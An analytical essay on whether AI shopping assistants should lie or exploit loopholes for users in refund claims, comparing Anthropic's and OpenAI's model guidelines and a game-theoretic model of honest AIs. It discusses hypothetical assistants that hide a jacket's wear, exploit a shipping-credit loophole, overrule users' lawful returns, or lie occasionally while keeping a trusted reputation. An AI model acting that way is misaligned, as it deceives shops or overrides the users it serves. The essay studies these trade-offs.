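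They also hold Claude to a higher standard when it acts on its own judgement than when it follows an instruction. If the customer only asks for the $120 back and Claude decides to conceal the wear, Claude would be more responsible for the lie than if the customer had asked for it.

According to another passage, Claude should imagine 1,000 different users sending the same message and choose the best response to all of them. Its decisions are therefore "more like policies than individual choices". In the passage's example, most people who ask which household chemicals make a dangerous gas are curious or want to stay safe, so Claude should probably answer.

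Claude should help a customer who writes "return this jacket for me", because most of 1,000 people sending that message probably have an unworn jacket. But everyone who writes "say I never wore it, although I did" wants the same lie, and granting 1,000 of those requests would cost the shop $70,000.

But the passage is mainly about not knowing what users intend, and it doesn't tell Claude to add up small harms. Askell and colleagues even write that Claude can help with some tasks that most users would misuse, if the possible harm is low. They don't specify whether "low" refers to the harm from one user or from all 1,000, which matters a lot in the jacket case.

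The honesty rules are much clearer. Claude should "basically never directly lie or actively deceive anyone it's interacting with", including a shop's clerk. Misleading someone with statements that are technically true also counts as deception. Claude therefore shouldn't submit a form that implies the jacket is unworn, even if the form has no box for wear.

These rules apply only to Claude's own statements. If the customer asks for help writing a false letter to send personally, the shop would lose the same $70, but the rules on harm decide whether Claude should help. Claude should probably refuse because it would be helping someone commit a small fraud, though this is a judgement call.

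Askell and colleagues also warn against refusing over unlikely harms, assuming bad intentions and lecturing people who haven't asked for moral advice. Claude may decline part of a task, but should say so instead of quietly doing it badly. In the jacket example, it could say that it won't describe the jacket as unworn and offer to ask for an exception. It wouldn't need to mention the other 99,999 customers.

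A company that Claude works for may restrict what Claude does but may not turn it against the users it is talking to. For example, a shop could tell Claude not to offer goodwill credits, but it couldn't tell Claude to deny a refund that the customer is legally owed and invent a reason.

### What OpenAI asks of its models

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI released the latest edition of its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement in situations that their instructions don't address. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the values behind the new edition include minimising harm, which includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions, and care, which includes considering the people affected and following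 professional norms.

Higher prices are a foreseeable consequence of thousands of false claims, but hardly of one. The reference to professional norms could also support treating an assistant somewhat like a lawyer, who can argue for only one side but can't lie.

In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) found the new Model Spec similar to the previous edition in philosophy and practice. He complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't explain what OpenAI wants in difficult cases.

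The October 2025 edition (OpenAI, 2025) is therefore probably still a useful guide to the details, although OpenAI has since revised it and changed some defaults. It sets out a chain of command in which OpenAI's fixed rules come first, followed by instructions from OpenAI, the developer and the user, in that order, and then defaults that context alone can override. A model should follow the user's instructions unless something higher in the chain rules them out.

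Several of that edition's rules bear on the jacket:

- **Other goals:** A model mustn't act as "an enforcer of laws or morality". It therefore shouldn't report the customer to the shop. OpenAI also doesn't want a model to try to benefit humanity directly unless someone instructs it to, so protecting all of the shop's customers can't become its own project.
- **Side effects:** A model should choose methods that cause little disruption to users and non-users. OpenAI's examples include spending money, sending emails and deleting files. None of them resembles a tiny price rise that many people share.
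- **Lying:** By default, a model shouldn't mislead users, developers or third parties, including by leaving out important facts. An explicit instruction can override this rule, but a vague one can't. "Get my $120 back" doesn't permit a lie.
- **Illicit behaviour:** A model mustn't help with it, whatever the user says. This would probably rule out a false statement about the jacket even if the customer explicitly asked for one.

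OpenAI gives a similar example, in which a user wants to copy a doctor's signature to speed up an insurance claim. The model should refuse to help with the forgery but treat the user's goal as acceptable and offer other help with the delay. An assistant could do the same by declining to hide the wear and offering to request an exception.

OpenAI also tells models to assume that users mean well, and not to question them about their intentions in order to decide whether to refuse. An assistant asked only to return the jacket shouldn't ask whether the customer is trying to cheat. It can still ask about the jacket's condition if the return form requires an answer.

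The table compares what the two documents probably imply for customers' requests:

| Request | Claude's constitution | OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec |
|---|---|---|
| "Return this jacket" (no sign that it is worn) | Help | Help |
| "I wore it once. Get my $120 back" | Ask openly for an exception | Ask openly for an exception |
| "Tell them I never wore it" | Refuse to lie | Refuse, because the return is probably illicit |
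| "Write a letter for me to send saying I never wore it" | Probably refuse, because of the harm rather than Claude's own honesty | Refuse, for the same reason as above |
| "Tell the hotel it's our anniversary" (it isn't) | Refuse to lie | Possibly comply, since an explicit instruction can override the honesty default |
| "Claim every credit I qualify for" | Help | Help |

The two documents differ most on the false anniversary. OpenAI lets the user decide about more small lies, while Anthropic worries that they would damage trust in Claude. In the last row, both support the user, even if 20,000 people make the same request and the shop has to raise its prices. Neither document explains when, if ever, honest claims become too costly to other people.

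### Three ways to design an agent

An assistant could do whatever its user wants within the law, which I call pure loyalty. This rule is easy to understand, and users can trust the assistant not to hold back for reasons of its own. Companies already have lawyers, data and control over the wording of their policies, so a fully loyal assistant might make disputes fairer. It also wouldn't have to estimate effects on people it knows nothing about. And if a policy is too generous, the company can change it.

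The main weakness of pure loyalty to the user is that many lawful actions do damage when thousands of people take them. Suppose a shop offers a $10 credit for any parcel that takes more than three days, but forgets that weekend orders always take four. A purely loyal assistant could advise all 20,000 of its users to order on Saturdays and claim the credit. If each user claimed once, the shop would pay $200,000. It would probably end the credit, and customers whose parcels were unexpectedly late would lose it too. The users as a group might then be worse off, even though the assistant had served each of them loyally.

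Pure loyalty also depends on the assistant obeying the law even when nobody enforces it. Hardly anyone goes to court over a $120 jacket, so an assistant that treated "unlikely to be punished" as "legal" would have no effective limit on what it did for its user.

A second approach is loyalty with fixed limits. The assistant works entirely for the user but never lies, fakes evidence or helps with fraud. Users can know these limits in advance, and shops can check whether an assistant respects them. The assistant can still argue strongly for a valid claim and doesn't need to calculate anyone's share of the cost.

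Fixed limits can miss harm that involves no dishonesty. The assistant in the parcel example tells the truth every time, so a rule against lying wouldn't stop it. A rule against exploiting loopholes might stop it, but then the assistant would have to judge what the company meant, as it would with the airline's flight changes.

Rigid limits can also make valid claims harder to submit. A return form might accept only "faulty" or "wrong size" as a reason, even though the law lets the customer return the item because they changed their mind. An assistant that won't choose a false reason may have to contact the shop another way. Some users would fill in the form themselves. If they did the same with the worn jacket, the limit would keep the assistant honest but wouldn't prevent the lie.

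The assistant could instead weigh the interests of the user, the shop and the other customers, perhaps giving the user extra weight, and explain its decision. This approach could stop the parcel scheme without a specific rule against it. It could also justify extra effort for a bereaved traveller whose situation no policy covers.

The biggest problem with an assistant that weighs all interests equally is that it might overrule users who are entirely within their rights. Suppose a customer changes their mind about an unworn jacket that is still worth $90 to them. The shop could resell it for $100, but handling the return costs $27. The return would create $10 of value at a cost of $27, leaving everyone together $17 worse off. The assistant would therefore advise against the return or refuse to make it, although the customer bought the jacket on the understanding that they could return it.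 Giving the user's interests extra weight would help in this case, but someone would have to decide how much.

Open weighing would also be unpredictable. The assistant rarely knows how much of a loss reaches other customers or how many similar claims the shop receives, so small changes in its guesses could change its decision. Users might also learn which sad stories work best. A fixed limit, such as a ban on lying, has borderline cases too, but a user can more easily predict whether a statement is a lie than how an assistant will value other people's money.

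Explaining the decision could make the assistant preachy. Few people who ask for help with a $15 refund want to hear about its effect on strangers' grocery bills. An assistant with fixed limits can also be preachy if it lectures people whenever it refuses, but it would never refuse most honest users.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's documents both come closest to loyalty with fixed limits, combined with some weighing of harm. Anthropic leaves more to Claude's judgement but makes honesty almost absolute. OpenAI relies more on its chain of command and lets users override more of the defaults.

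### Whether an honest assistant would lose its users

An honest assistant can cost its user money. If a dishonest one always gets away with returning the worn jacket, its user is $70 better off than someone who keeps their jacket. In Köbis and colleagues' experiments, people asked for more cheating when they could give a machine a general goal instead of exact instructions. Some users might therefore choose an assistant that treats "get my $120 back" as permission to lie.

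The advantage is smaller if shops sometimes catch the lie. If the shop detects 20% of false claims, and getting caught costs the customer $100 in lost benefits, a false claim is worth 80% of $70 minus 20% of $100, or $36 on average. Honest requests for an exception would be worth as much if the shop granted about half of them, but few shops would do that for worn clothes.

But most returns are honest, and a trusted assistant could make those easier. If the shop refunded the assistant's users immediately, a user who made ten ordinary returns a year and valued each faster refund at $5 would gain $50 a year, more than the $36 from one false claim. The figures are invented, but they suggest that an honest assistant could compete if shops reward its honesty and most users have little interest in cheating.

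Ao and Wu are more pessimistic. In their model of an AI that can only cooperate, pairs of people choose an AI, see each other's choice and then cooperate or cheat. In their example, each person gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 5 and the cooperator gets nothing. Some people are selfish. The others, conditional cooperators, get satisfaction worth another 3 points when both people cooperate, but cheat if they expect the other person to.

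Nobody can see what type another person is. Without AI, conditional cooperators would risk cooperating only if they made up at least half of the population. An AI that can't cheat makes some cooperation possible even when they are less common. If *x* is their share of the population, and it is between one-sixth and one-half, the share of them who choose the restricted AI is:

*1 − (1 − x) ÷ 5x*

The points in the table exclude the extra satisfaction from cooperating, because Ao and Wu assume that whichever type earns more points becomes more common.

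| Conditional cooperators in the population | Share of them who use the restricted AI | Their average points | Selfish people's average points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 70% | 1.31 | 2.12 |
| 25% | 40% | 1.02 | 1.40 |
| 16.7% | 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Selfish people can exploit users of the restricted AI, so conditional cooperators become less common. Once they make up only a sixth of the population, nobody wants the restricted AI.

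If people could see only half the time which AI the other side used, the decline would stop when a third of the population were still conditional cooperators. The restricted AI would lose its last users sooner, because a promise that others can't see is less useful.

The model is a theoretical argument without data, and it differs from refunds in important ways. A shop can inspect a jacket before refunding it, whereas the cooperators in the model have no such protection. An honest customer gives up a possible gain and may pay slightly higher prices because of other people's lies, but doesn't face a cheat directly. Preferences would probably also change slowly, while people can switch assistants in a day.

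If people can refuse to deal with users of the unrestricted AI, selfish people and conditional cooperators may both choose the restricted one. The two groups then earn equal points, and the share of conditional cooperators stops falling. Selfish people still do better in some other outcomes, and the model doesn't predict which outcome will occur.

Shops could create a similar incentive by refusing returns from assistants they don't trust, or by inspecting those returns more carefully. Zhang and Xu propose a certification system that could support this. Platforms would have to accept agents that met certain standards, such as clear authorisation from the user and records that others can check, but could refuse agents that didn't. Certification would also stop platforms from using safety as an excuse to block every assistant that helps customers claim what they are owed. The proposed standards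 aren't designed around refund honesty, but a shop could reasonably also require agents to describe returned items truthfully.

Certification would have to include repeated checks. Ao and Wu find that an occasionally failing restriction can attract more users than a perfect one, because others still trust it and its users sometimes get to cheat. An assistant that was honest about 95 jackets and lied about five could keep most of the benefits of a good reputation, and a shop that inspected few returns might never notice.
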